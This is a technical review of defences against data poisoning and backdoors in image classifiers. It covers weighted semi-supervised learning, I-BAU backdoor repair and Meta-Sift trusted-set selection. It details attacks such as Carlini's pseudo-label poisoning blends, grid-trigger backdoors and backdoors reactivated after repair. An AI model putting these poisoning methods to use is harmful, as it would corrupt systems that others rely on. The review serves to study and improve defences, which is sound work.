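| Labelled training images | UDA | UDA with weights | FixMatch | FixMatch with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
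| 250 | 8.76 | 5.53 | 5.23 | 5.05 |
| 500 | 6.68 | 5.38 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 5.87 | 5.17 | 4.82 | 4.68 |
| 2,000 | 5.51 | 5.14 | – | – |
| 4,000 | 5.29 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.35 |

The largest gain is for UDA with 250 labels, but the weighted version also learned from 1,024 held-out labels that the first column leaves out, for a total of 1,274. Plain UDA had an error of 5.87% with 1,000 training labels and 5.51% with 2,000, so training on the held-out images would probably have given most of the improvement. Earlier methods, however, used about 5,000 held-out labels to tune their settings by hand. The gains for FixMatch are under 0.2 points, about as large as the variation between runs.

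On IMDb film reviews, the researchers used 20 labelled reviews for training, 20 held-out ones and about 70,000 unlabelled ones. The weights reduced the error from 8.98% to 8.51%. Training on the 20 labelled reviews alone gave an error of 39.4%. Twenty held-out reviews are very few for setting 70,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the error kept falling as the held-out set grew from 64 images to 5,000. The look-ahead method stopped improving at about 100 trusted images in its test with background noise, so the number a defender needs evidently depends on the task and the method.

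Learning a separate weight for each unlabelled example gave lower error than using the same algorithm to learn one weight for all of them.

### Unlabelled data from unknown classes

Scraped data often includes examples that belong to none of the labelled classes. A search for animals may return cars, which the model can only classify as some kind of animal. With enough of these images, semi-supervised learning can do worse than training on the labelled data alone. Researchers call a method "safe" if adding unlabelled data never makes the model worse. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) uses a looser definition, which requires theoretical guarantees at least about as strong as those for labelled data alone.

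Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed DS3L for this problem in *Safe Deep Semi-Supervised Learning for Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data*. Like *Meta-Weight-Net*, it learns a weighting function, typically with a few hundred parameters, but the function takes the example itself as input instead of its loss. The updates use the one-step look-ahead and again roughly triple the training time. Guo and colleagues use the same labelled examples in the inner and outer problems, unlike Ren, Yeh and Schwing.

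The DS3L experiments used six of the ten classes in each of two image collections, with 60 labelled digits from MNIST and 2,400 labelled animals from CIFAR-10. The unlabelled sets had 30,000 images for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, some from the other four classes. When 40% of the unlabelled images came from those other classes, many existing methods did worse than supervised learning. DS3L still did better than supervised learning when the share was above 60%.

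Guo and colleagues also state that DS3L is "never worse than learning from merely labeled data". However, their theorem compares DS3L with the supervised model only on average loss over the labelled training examples, not on error on new data. It also defines the supervised model as the one with the lowest possible loss on those examples, so DS3L can at best match it.

The weighted method can match the training loss of ordinary supervised training if the weighting function can give every unlabelled example zero weight, which reduces the inner problem to supervised training, and if the algorithm solves the inner and outer problems exactly. But a network with the lowest training loss on 60 images may be badly overfitted, so matching its loss doesn't guarantee accuracy on new images.

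A second theorem bounds the loss on new data from choosing the weighting function on a small labelled sample, with an error term of order $\sqrt{d\ln n/n}$ for $d$ outer variables and $n$ labels. With 100 outer variables and 60 labels, the full term is above 5. A model that assigns equal probability to all six classes has a loss of only 1.8, so the bound is too loose to be useful at that size. The evidence for DS3L's safety is therefore mainly experimental. *Diverse Teacher-Students for Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Mismatch* (2024) adds that methods which use one model to classify examples and detect unknown classes can confuse known and unknown examples during training.

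### Selecting a subset, and learning how far to trust a guess

In *RETRIEVE*, Killamsetty, Zhao and colleagues (2021) select a subset of the unlabelled data instead of weighting every example. In the formulation given by their software toolkit, CORDS, the outer variable is a subset of at most $k$ unlabelled examples, chosen to minimise the loss on the labelled data after training with that subset. This amounts to giving each unlabelled example a weight of 0 or 1, with at most $k$ weights equal to 1.

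The main purpose is speed. Killamsetty and colleagues report training about three times as fast in the standard setting, with little loss of accuracy. When the data had unbalanced classes or came partly from a different distribution, training was five times as fast as with the best robust methods.

*Semi-Supervised Regression with Heteroscedastic Pseudo-Labels* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) weights pseudo-labels that are guesses of continuous values, such as the age of a person in a photograph. A small auxiliary network estimates a variance $\sigma^2$ for each pseudo-label, and the method weights that pseudo-label's squared error by $1/\sigma^2$. The outer problem trains the auxiliary network to lower the main model's error on a separate batch of labelled examples.

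Sun and colleagues compared learned weights with and without the nested problems, which the inverter study did not do. With 5% of the faces in one collection labelled, the average error was 9.51 years with equal weights, 9.91 years when they trained the auxiliary network jointly with the main model, and 9.18 years with the bilevel method. Joint training can lower its loss by giving a high variance to any guess that is hard to fit, including correct ones. The bilevel method added only about 10% to the time per training step, because it limited the hypergradient to the last layer.

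### How pseudo-labels spread an attacker's error

An attacker who controls only unlabelled data can still make the model give an image a false label. In Carlini's attack, the attacker takes a target image, such as a particular dog, and a labelled image from the class they want the model to assign to it, such as a cat. They blend the two in varying proportions and add the blends and the target to the unlabelled data.

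As a simple example, suppose images lie along a line, with a labelled cat at 0, a labelled dog at 10 and the target dog at 7. In each round, the model becomes confident about any unlabelled image within 1.5 of one it has already labelled. The attacker adds images at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the target at 7. The label "cat" reaches the image at 1 in the first round and spreads one image further each round, reaching the target in the seventh. The label "dog" never reaches the target because 7 is too far from 10. If the attacker had left out the image at 4, the label "cat" would have stopped at 3. Ordinary cats near 0 and dogs near 10 keep their correct labels.

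Carlini observed this spread in a real network. In one FixMatch run, the model learned the starting image's correct label within about ten epochs, and the false label reached the target at about epoch 80. The attack worked best when the blends were three times as dense near the starting image as near the target. When their density fell to zero at the target, all eight attempts with 0.1% poison failed because the false label spread only about nine tenths of the way there.

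Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or 50 images on CIFAR-10, succeeded in 67% of attempts on average across three data sets and three recent methods. With 0.5%, the success rate was 91%. The poisoning did not reduce test accuracy. The attack worked better against more accurate methods, perhaps because they extract more information from the unlabelled data. An attacker who knew none of the labelled images still succeeded about half the time by poisoning 1% of the unlabelled data.

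### Backdoors with correct pseudo-labels

Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, planted backdoors by poisoning 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images on CIFAR-10. They took images from the target class and added a faint, repetitive grid as the trigger. The grid covers the whole image, so it survives the heavy distortions used in training.

The model first learns to recognise the class and gives the poisoned images the correct pseudo-label. As training continues, it learns to predict the class from the grid alone, since a grid is much simpler than the features of a horse. At test time, adding the grid to an image of anything else makes the model classify it as a horse. The attacker doesn't need to know the labelled data or the network's architecture.

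For most combinations of data and method, the model assigned above 80% of triggered images from other classes to the target class. This attack success rate was near 50% for some combinations, including FlexMatch on house numbers and on STL-10, another image collection. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Using too many poisoned images made the attack less effective because the model gave some of them other labels, which weakened the link between the grid and the target class. Connor and Emanuele used a more visible trigger and varied the poisoned images to influence their pseudo-labels, achieving average success rates of up to 96.9% against FixMatch.

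### Partial defences

Carlini found that grouping similar images and removing the largest group could eliminate the blends. But this depends on a good measure of similarity, and an attacker could defeat a simple one by changing the colours or shifting the images slightly.

Carlini's other defence monitors training. After each epoch, it records how the model's prediction for each unlabelled image has changed. If changes for one image regularly precede similar changes for another, the first image probably influenced the second. Ordinary images depend on many others, whereas the poisoned blends depend mainly on each other. For each image, the defence calculates the average mismatch between its changes and those of the five images whose earlier changes match them most closely. In one CIFAR-10 run, this average was about 0.02 for ordinary images and below 0.0002 for every poisoned one.

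The method separated poisoned from clean images perfectly whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, it still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were mostly near-duplicates, so removing them does little harm to the model. The developer must then retrain the model without the flagged images, which doubles the training time. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat this defence.

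Shejwalkar and colleagues tried several existing defences against their backdoor. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on the labelled images. Fine-pruning does the same after removing parts of the network that clean images barely activate. Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher for the original. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) looks for examples that the model learns unusually quickly and trains against them. The table gives results for FixMatch in per cent.

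| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | House numbers, attack success | House numbers, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 93.5 | 97.1 | 94.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 92.9 | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| Fine-pruning | 82.6 | 91.7 | 98.1 | 95.1 |
| NAD | 64.0 | 88.4 | 92.1 | 82.3 |
| ABL | 89.3 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 94.0 |

NAD did best, but it lowered accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on house numbers, and the model still misclassified most triggered images. ABL failed because the heavy distortions keep the loss on poisoned images close to the loss on clean ones, so there is no quick drop in loss to detect.

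### Would the weights stop these attacks?

None of these studies tests bilevel weights against poisoned unlabelled data. The studies by Ren, Yeh and Schwing, by Guo and colleagues, and by Sun and colleagues all used data that no attacker had altered. Carlini, and separately Shejwalkar and colleagues, attacked methods that do not learn weights for individual examples.

The designs of DS3L and Carlini's attack suggest that the weights would offer limited protection. DS3L was built to handle many irrelevant images, often 40% or more of the unlabelled data, which make the model visibly worse on the labelled classes. Carlini's 50 blends change the prediction for one chosen image. As with the regularisation penalty, such a narrow change may not affect the outer problem unless the held-out set contains something similar to that image. The blends nearest the starting image might even gain weight,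 because they look like cats and their pseudo-label is "cat".

Weighting may help against the blends nearest the target. In small experiments on artificial data, Ren, Yeh and Schwing found that the weights fell most for points close to the learned boundary but on the wrong side of it. Blends that resemble a dog but have the pseudo-label "cat" fit that description. However, those experiments used 30 held-out points on a plane, which can cover the area around a boundary far better than 1,024 images can cover the possible photographs of ten classes.

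Carlini also tested the effect of more labels, although those labels were in the training set and not in an outer problem. Going from 40 to 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 cut the success rate of attacks on MixMatch, an older method, from five in eight to one in eight. Against FixMatch, seven in eight attacks succeeded with either number of labels.

The backdoor is harder to defend against by weighting, because the pseudo-labels of the poisoned images are correct. On CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, clean accuracy was higher with the attack (93.5%) than without it (91.1%). Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the grid helps the model learn the target class. If so, minimising the held-out loss would tend to give the poisoned images more weight.

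A direct test would be straightforward because Carlini attacked UDA and FixMatch, the same two methods to which Ren, Yeh and Schwing added weights. One could repeat the attack on the weighted versions and record the weights of the 50 blends as the false label spreads, to see whether solving the outer problem lowers their weights before the label reaches the target.

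## Removing a backdoor from a trained network with a few clean examples

The bilevel defences described so far all act during training, so the defender needs the training data. Often the defender has only a finished model, perhaps downloaded from a public repository. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), which repairs such a model with a small trusted set. I-BAU also addresses a weakness shared by penalties and example weights, which work poorly against backdoors because a backdoor barely changes the trusted loss.

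### The trigger as the inner variable

Suppose a classifier gives each road sign the score $3x_1 + 5x_2$ and reports a speed limit if the score is positive and a stop sign if negative. The feature $x_1$ is 1 for speed limits and −1 for stop signs, and $x_2$ is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 otherwise. A clean stop sign scores −3, with a logistic loss of 0.05. A sticker raises the score to 2, so the classifier reports a speed limit. Since $x_2$ is 0 on every clean sign, the derivative of the trusted loss with respect to the sticker's weight is zero, however many clean signs the defender collects.

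If the defender puts the sticker on a trusted stop sign and keeps the correct label, the loss rises to 2.13 and the derivative becomes 0.88. One gradient step of size 2 changes the two weights to 4.76 and 3.24. The stop sign with the sticker now scores −1.52, so the classifier recognises it again. A real defender does not know about the sticker and has to search for it.

I-BAU makes this search the inner problem:

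$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\; H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, the $(x_i, y_i)$ are the trusted examples, and $\delta$ is a change to the input of size at most $C$. The inner problem is to find the single change that raises the average loss most when added to every trusted image. The outer problem is to adjust the network to classify the changed images correctly.

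The inner problem here fits a trigger, rather than fitting a model to untrusted data as in the earlier cases, and the outer variables are all the network's parameters. Both levels use only the trusted set. The untrusted data affect the repair only through the parameters it starts from.

Adversarial training against evasion attacks has a similar objective but finds a separate change for each image. A backdoor trigger has to work on any image, so I-BAU uses one change for all of them. The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so the search raises the loss on the correct label rather than lowering the loss on a particular wrong one. Older methods such as Neural Cleanse reconstruct a trigger for each class and assume that the attacker targets only a few classes.

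Zeng and colleagues set $C$ to 10 in their main experiments. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, this bound allows every value to change by 0.18, so the trigger does not have to be faint. In a test on traffic signs, bounds above the real trigger's size of 8.7 worked well and had little effect on accuracy, so the researchers recommend a generous bound.

### Differentiating through the search

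Each round starts from $\delta = 0$ and takes a few gradient steps that increase the loss. The algorithm then computes the hypergradient

$$\nabla_\theta H \;-\; \nabla^2_{\theta\delta}H\,\big[\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big]^{-1}\nabla_\delta H,$$

takes a gradient step in $\theta$ and starts the next round. The first term is the effect of the parameters on the loss with the trigger held fixed. The second accounts for how the trigger would change in response to new parameters, and comes from the same implicit differentiation as in the inverter detector. The Hessian here concerns changes to the input, so it is only 3,072 by 3,072, although the researchers' network has roughly 300,000 parameters. I-BAU never forms this matrix, and approximates the product with about five steps of an iterative solver.

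Ordinary adversarial training leaves out the second term. This makes no difference at an exact maximum inside the bound, where the slope $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, but it gives the wrong gradient if the search stops early and the slope is not zero. For example, if $H = \theta\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2$ and $\theta = 2$, the worst trigger is $\delta = 2$, and the worst-case loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ has derivative 2. One search step of size 0.1 from $\delta = 0$ reaches only $\delta = 0.2$, where the first term alone gives a derivative of 0.2, a tenth of the correct value. The second term adds the missing 1.8, which is the remaining slope (1.8) times the rate at which the best trigger changes with $\theta$ (1). With many input dimensions, stopping early can also distort the direction of the update, because the search gets further in some directions than in others.

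The correction is exact in this example because $H$ is quadratic in $\delta$. For a network it is only approximate, because the derivation assumes a slope of zero and the correction matters only when the slope is not zero. Zeng and colleagues argue that second-order methods generally tolerate errors of this kind. They also tried adversarial training with an existing algorithm for finding universal triggers. Its results varied widely over 20 runs, while I-BAU's were much steadier. The two methods differ in their search algorithm as well as their gradient, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the second term.

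### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Zeng and colleagues prove that the computed hypergradient approaches the correct one as the search takes more steps. They assume that the loss is smooth and "strongly convex" in $\delta$, but they probably meant strongly concave, which a search for a maximum requires. A network's loss is generally neither strongly convex nor strongly concave in $\delta$.

Two further theorems bound the error on new images that carry a trigger. They assume that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the new images, and that the inputs and parameters are bounded. For linear models with $d$ input values, one term of the bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$ than in the corresponding result for separate changes to each image. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

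Another term depends only on the number of trusted examples and the desired confidence. At 95% confidence it is 0.05 for 5,000 examples and 0.37 for 100, so with 100 examples the theorem cannot guarantee an error below 37%. The bound for neural networks includes the same term and also grows slowly with the network's width. In experiments on three architectures, however, the gap between training and test error shrank from 0.35 to 0.24 points as width increased. This is the opposite of the trend in the bound, although the researchers present it as agreeing with the theorem.

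### The original experiments

Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and gave the defender 5,000 clean images. The table shows percentages before and after repair for some of the attacks. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network assign each image to the class after its true one. The last row covers an attack with seven triggers, each with its own target class.

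| Attack | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | Traffic signs, accuracy | Traffic signs, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 84.9 → 83.4 | 98.3 → 12.3 | 97.7 → 99.4 | 99.2 → 3.3 |
| Blended picture | 84.8 → 82.3 | 99.8 → 13.0 | 97.4 → 98.9 | 99.9 → 5.0 |
| Smooth pattern | 85.3 → 83.5 | 99.2 → 18.3 | 97.9 → 99.0 | 99.9 → 0.2 |
| Watermark | 84.9 → 83.6 | 100.0 → 3.4 | 97.8 → 99.4 | 100.0 → 2.6 |
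| All-to-all | 86.4 → 80.3 | 85.0 → 10.5 | 97.1 → 99.1 | 95.4 → 0.0 |
| Seven triggers | 86.0 → 77.4 | 98.4 → 13.0 | 97.2 → 99.1 | 99.4 → 4.2 |

Random guessing would produce the attacker's class 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, so most of these backdoors had nearly stopped working. Each of the six competing defences failed in at least three of the eight single-trigger tests on CIFAR-10, either leaving attack success above 20% or lowering accuracy by more than 10 points.

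With only 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced the watermark's success rate to 4.0%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the backdoor intact. DeepInspect, another method that reconstructs triggers, reduced attack success to 1.1%, but accuracy fell to 69.5%. A hundred images are very few for adjusting 300,000 outer variables. The repair presumably works because it starts from a trained network and takes few steps. This test used only the watermark trigger, which had been the easiest for I-BAU to remove in the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

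On average, I-BAU took 6.8 seconds to bring attack success below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 seconds for the fastest alternative and almost 19 minutes for the slowest. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success, so cannot tell when to stop. The reported accuracy also depends on when I-BAU stops, because more rounds tend to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers reported I-BAU's results at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective competing defence.

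### Accuracy without a known stopping point

Later evaluations suggest that I-BAU's results depend heavily on when it stops and on its other settings. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, considered only rounds with an attack success rate of at most 10% and chose the most accurate of them. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU then lost between 0.7 and 4.6 points of accuracy, depending on the attack. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 15 defences with their default settings across several architectures and attacks. I-BAU's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 39% even without poisoning, and the attack success rate with poisoning was still about 25%. On ImageNet-1K, a much larger image collection, accuracy fell to almost zero. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are, but a defender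 who cannot measure attack success has little basis for choosing better settings.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. In one of the CIFAR-100 tests by Song and colleagues, I-BAU reduced overall accuracy by 0.7 points but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by 29.5 points. That class was not the attacker's target, so checking the target class would not have revealed the damage.

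*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) compared repairs of poisoned CIFAR-10 models with repairs of nearly identical models that had no working backdoor. I-BAU removed the BadNets backdoor in all 11 runs. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points in the poisoned models and 5.7 in the others, so most of the loss seems to come from the procedure itself. A user who runs I-BAU on every downloaded model as a precaution would take this loss even when a model had no backdoor.

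Plain fine-tuning on clean images also removed BadNets in all 11 runs, and lowered the poisoned models' accuracy by only 1.0 points. In the road-sign example, clean training could not change the sticker's weight, but a network processes clean and triggered images with the same parameters, so training on clean images can weaken the backdoor by accident. This is unreliable, since fine-tuning and two related methods succeeded in only 1 of 69 runs against four other attacks.

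### Triggers that survive the repair

I-BAU searches for a pattern to add to the image, but in Zeng and colleagues' tests it also worked against other kinds of trigger. It reduced the success rate of WaNet, which slightly warps the image, from 99.6% to 10.8%, and that of an attack with a different trigger for each image from 99.2% to 9.6%.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested I-BAU on a wider range of attacks, using 5% of CIFAR-10's training data as the trusted set:

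| Attack | Change to the image | Attack success before and after (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 99.7 → 1.5 | 90.0 → 89.9 |
| WaNet | slight warp | 99.9 → 2.8 | 87.3 → 82.5 |
| Input-aware | different pattern for each image | 99.9 → 4.3 | 92.0 → 88.2 |
| Refool | reflection | 99.3 → 12.3 | 91.3 → 85.1 |
| Blended | faint second picture | 100.0 → 46.4 | 91.0 → 90.0 |
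| SIG | wave pattern, correct labels | 99.4 → 93.6 | 88.8 → 85.8 |
| Narcissus | optimised pattern, correct labels | 99.8 → 99.7 | 91.2 → 88.7 |

I-BAU barely affected SIG, even though SIG adds a pattern to the image, which is the kind of trigger in I-BAU's objective. The correct labels on the poisoned images seem to matter more than the form of the trigger. Zhu and colleagues explain that clean-label attacks entangle the trigger with features that the network uses to recognise the class, so removing one tends to damage the other. Their method, BI-BAU, reduced the success rates of SIG and Narcissus to 0.5% and 2.2%, but accuracy fell by 10.5 and 8.9 points.

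*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) tested defences against a backdoor that becomes fully active only when the model's owner later makes the model forget some of its training data. I-BAU was the only defence tested that significantly weakened this backdoor, though it did not remove it.

### Backdoors that return

A backdoor can be easy to restore even when the attack success rate is low. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired poisoned CIFAR-10 models and then trained them for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column gives the result of the same training on a model that never had a backdoor.

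| Attack | Poisoned images in 1,000 | After I-BAU | After further training | Clean model after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Blended | 1 | 5.8 | 100.0 | 8.1 |
| SSBA | 10 | 1.6 | 94.0 | 1.3 |
| Label-consistent | 2 | 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.3 |

A single poisoned image was enough to restore the blended backdoor. On a larger network, ResNet-50, BadNets reached only 18% and the label-consistent attack 24%, but the other two attacks still exceeded 90%. Other repair methods had the same weakness. Min and colleagues also developed an attack that reactivates the backdoor without further training, by learning small changes to the input using only queries to the repaired model.

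The road-sign classifier shows how a backdoor can survive repair. The repaired classifier recognised the stop sign, but the sticker's weight had fallen only from 5 to 3.24, so the link was still strong. Zhu and colleagues found similar evidence in networks, using a coefficient introduced in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024). It compares a repaired network's internal response to the trigger with that of the original backdoored network, on a scale from 0 to 1. For WaNet, the coefficient was still 0.68 after I-BAU, even though attack success had fallen to 2.8%, compared with 0.18 after BI-BAU.

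Repairs can last longer if the defender knows the real trigger. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned models on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger, attack success after the further training stayed below 5% for the four attacks in the table, and below 7% on ResNet-50. The parameters of these models had moved further from their backdoored values than those of the other repaired models. An approximate trigger may therefore correct the network's output without removing the backdoor it learned.

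### Trusted images from another source

The trusted images should be free of poison and resemble the original training data, but someone who has only downloaded a model may not have such images. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with synthetic images, brightness-altered images and images from another collection. Repaired models lost considerably more accuracy with these substitutes, especially when the method fine-tuned the network. The study tested SAU, which is closely related to I-BAU, but not I-BAU itself. I-BAU probably has the same problem because it also adjusts the whole network on the trusted images.

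## Finding a trusted set inside poisoned data

The bilevel defences described so far start with examples known to be clean. A developer who scrapes everything from the web has no such set and must pick one out of data that an attacker may have altered. Collecting fresh data may not be possible either. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where guaranteeing clean data would require monitoring how contributors record and upload their videos.

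Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured how pure a trusted set has to be and how well people and existing filters can find one, then developed a bilevel method for the job. (Zeng also led the work on I-BAU.)

### How much poison a trusted set can tolerate

The researchers put poisoned examples into the trusted sets of five defences: I-BAU, Neural Cleanse, Meta-Weight-Net, a detector that looks for triggers in an image's frequency spectrum, and MNTD, which learns to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. The measure for MNTD is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. All results are percentages.

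| Defence | Measure | Clean trusted set | Poison in the trusted set | Result with that poison | No defence, or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | poison caught | 99.95 | 1 in 100 | 3.11 | 50 |
| MNTD | AUROC | 99.92 | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78 | 50 |
| I-BAU | attack success | 12.58 | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82 | 97.4 |
| Neural Cleanse | attack success | 18.83 | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67 | 97.4 |
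| Meta-Weight-Net | test accuracy | 91.18 | 20 in 100 | 81.84 | 69.99 |

Only the I-BAU test shows damage from "less than 1%" of poison in the trusted set, although the abstract of *META-SIFT* makes this claim more generally and Han and colleagues repeat it for all five defences. Meta-Weight-Net lost nine points of accuracy when 20% of its trusted labels were wrong. The attack had also flipped 20% of the training labels, so the trusted set was no cleaner than the data it was supposed to correct. Even so, Meta-Weight-Net beat ordinary training by 12 points.

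The frequency detector's collapse may not be typical either. In a later test, Zeng and colleagues drew the detector's 100 trusted images at random from data that was 5% poisoned. Such a set contains five poisoned images on average, but the detector still caught 45% of the BadNets poison.

I-BAU's result is more worrying, and newer work on a similar repair supports it. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repairs CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method looks for changes that most disturb the model's internal representation of clean images, then trains the model to resist them. After repair with 20,000 clean images, the attack success rate was 0.8%. Adding one image with the trigger and the attacker's label raised it to 19%, two to 69%, and twenty to 99%. The added images all went into the target class, which had only 20 clean images, so the poison was more concentrated than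 "one in 20,000" suggests. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 60% and 61% throughout, so it would not have alerted the defender.

Some methods degrade more slowly when the trusted set contains poisoned examples. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's parameters and check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples. If it doesn't, the model is probably processing that input unusually. When 5% of the trusted images had the same trigger as the attack, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the version that averages over all trusted examples, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares classes separately. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect. Each example has little influence on an average over 2,500, whereas a repair like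 I-BAU's trains the network directly on the trusted set, including any poisoned examples.

The size of the trusted set also matters, so a defender cannot keep only the few examples that seem safest. *NT-ML* (2025) reports that several defences failed when the clean set was 1% of the training data, with attack success near 80% or higher.

### What people can see

Zeng and colleagues also ran the inspection test that Han and colleagues cite. They built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack, and assigned three of the 48 inspectors to each set. The inspectors came from three data-labelling companies and saw every image with its label. The inspectors flagged about 9% of the clean images. The last column of the table shows the share of poison among the images the inspectors would have approved, using that rate for all three types of attack.

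| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poison missed | Poison among approved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8% | 1.0% |
| Images and labels | 10 | 11% | 1.3% |
| Images only | 5 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

When the labels were correct, inspection hardly improved on the original 10%, because the only clue was a slight disturbance of the pixels. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) proposed attacks that don't change the labels, because it found that someone looking through about 300 suspicious images from an older attack would find about 20 obviously mislabelled ones.

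Even the 1.3% in the second row may be too much, since it amounts to 13 poisoned images in 1,000, and eight were enough to defeat I-BAU. But the amount of poison left depends on how much there was to begin with. If the data had contained 1% instead of 10%, the same inspectors would have left only about 0.1%.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested whether people could spot poisoned images. Twenty people, briefed on what triggers tend to look like, had to pick the one poisoned image out of five. They chose wrongly about 80% of the time, as often as by guessing, and did no better on two datasets with higher resolution than CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

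### What automatic filters can find

Zeng and colleagues also tested five filters that score how unusual each image is. They kept the 100 least unusual images of each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of those in the attacker's target class were clean. Spectral filtering looks for a direction in which a network's features, the numbers it computes internally for each image, vary more than expected. Self-influence measures how much an image affects the model's loss on that same image.

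| Selection method | Cats labelled "dog" | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3% | 90% | 90% | 66.7% |
| Distance to the class average | 92% | 90% | 90% | 63% |
| Distance to a class image reconstructed from the model | 93.3% | 0% | 72.7% | 62% |
| Spectral filtering | 82.7% | 94% | 87% | 76% |
| Loss early in training | 69% | 82% | 92.4% | 67% |
| Self-influence | 72% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 70.3% |

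The Narcissus and Poison Frogs attacks leave the labels correct. Every filter did worse than random selection against at least one attack, and against Narcissus one filter selected only poisoned images. These figures cover only the target class. The other nine classes contain no poison in these attacks, so the 24 poisoned images that spectral filtering selected under BadNets make up 2.4% of the whole set of 1,000. That is still three times the amount that defeated I-BAU.

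Three of the filters use a model trained on the poisoned data, which may explain part of the failure. Dey and Islam (2026) isolated this effect in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, using an attack that changes 3% of the labels and none of the images. They checked whether each image's label agreed with the labels of the most similar images. With the poisoned model's features, this test had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than chance. With features from a public network that was not trained on the labels, it reached 0.967. The poisoned model had learned to place dogs mislabelled as cats among the real cats, so their labels matched those of the images around them.

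### Splitting the data against itself

Meta-Sift looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. With $B$ for the part used for training, the problem is

$$\max_{B}\; \sum_{i\notin B}\ell_i\big(\theta^*(B)\big), \qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{i\in B}\ell_i(\theta).$$

$B$ must contain at least half of the data and the same number of examples from each class. The method assumes that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned examples. The outer problem has no trusted set, so it has to rely on the assumption that most of the data are clean.

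With the three points 1, 1.2 and 8 from the example of the mean, there are three ways to train on two points and test on the third:

| Training points | Fitted value | Loss on the remaining point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 | 1.1 | 23.8 |
| 1 and 8 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 1.2 and 8 | 4.6 | 6.5 |

The first split has the highest loss, so the method keeps 1 and 1.2 without using any trusted values. Without the requirement on the size of $B$, training on the 8 alone would give the highest loss, 47.6, and the method would keep the 8 instead.

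Trying every split of 50,000 images is impossible, so Zeng and colleagues replace the choice between the two parts with a weight $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\max_{\lambda}\; \sum_i (1-\lambda_i)\,\ell_i\big(\theta^*(\lambda)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\lambda)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \lambda_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

As in Meta-Weight-Net, a small network then computes each weight from the example's loss. This version drops the explicit limit on size, so the algorithm compensates by starting with large weights for nearly all examples and stopping early.

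The algorithm first trains a classifier on all the data for one epoch. In a second epoch it trains the classifier and the weighting network together, much as Meta-Weight-Net does, but updates the weighting network using gradients from only a few selected layers. The printed update rule for the weighting network descends the gradient of the outer objective, although the problem is to maximise that objective. This is presumably a misprint.

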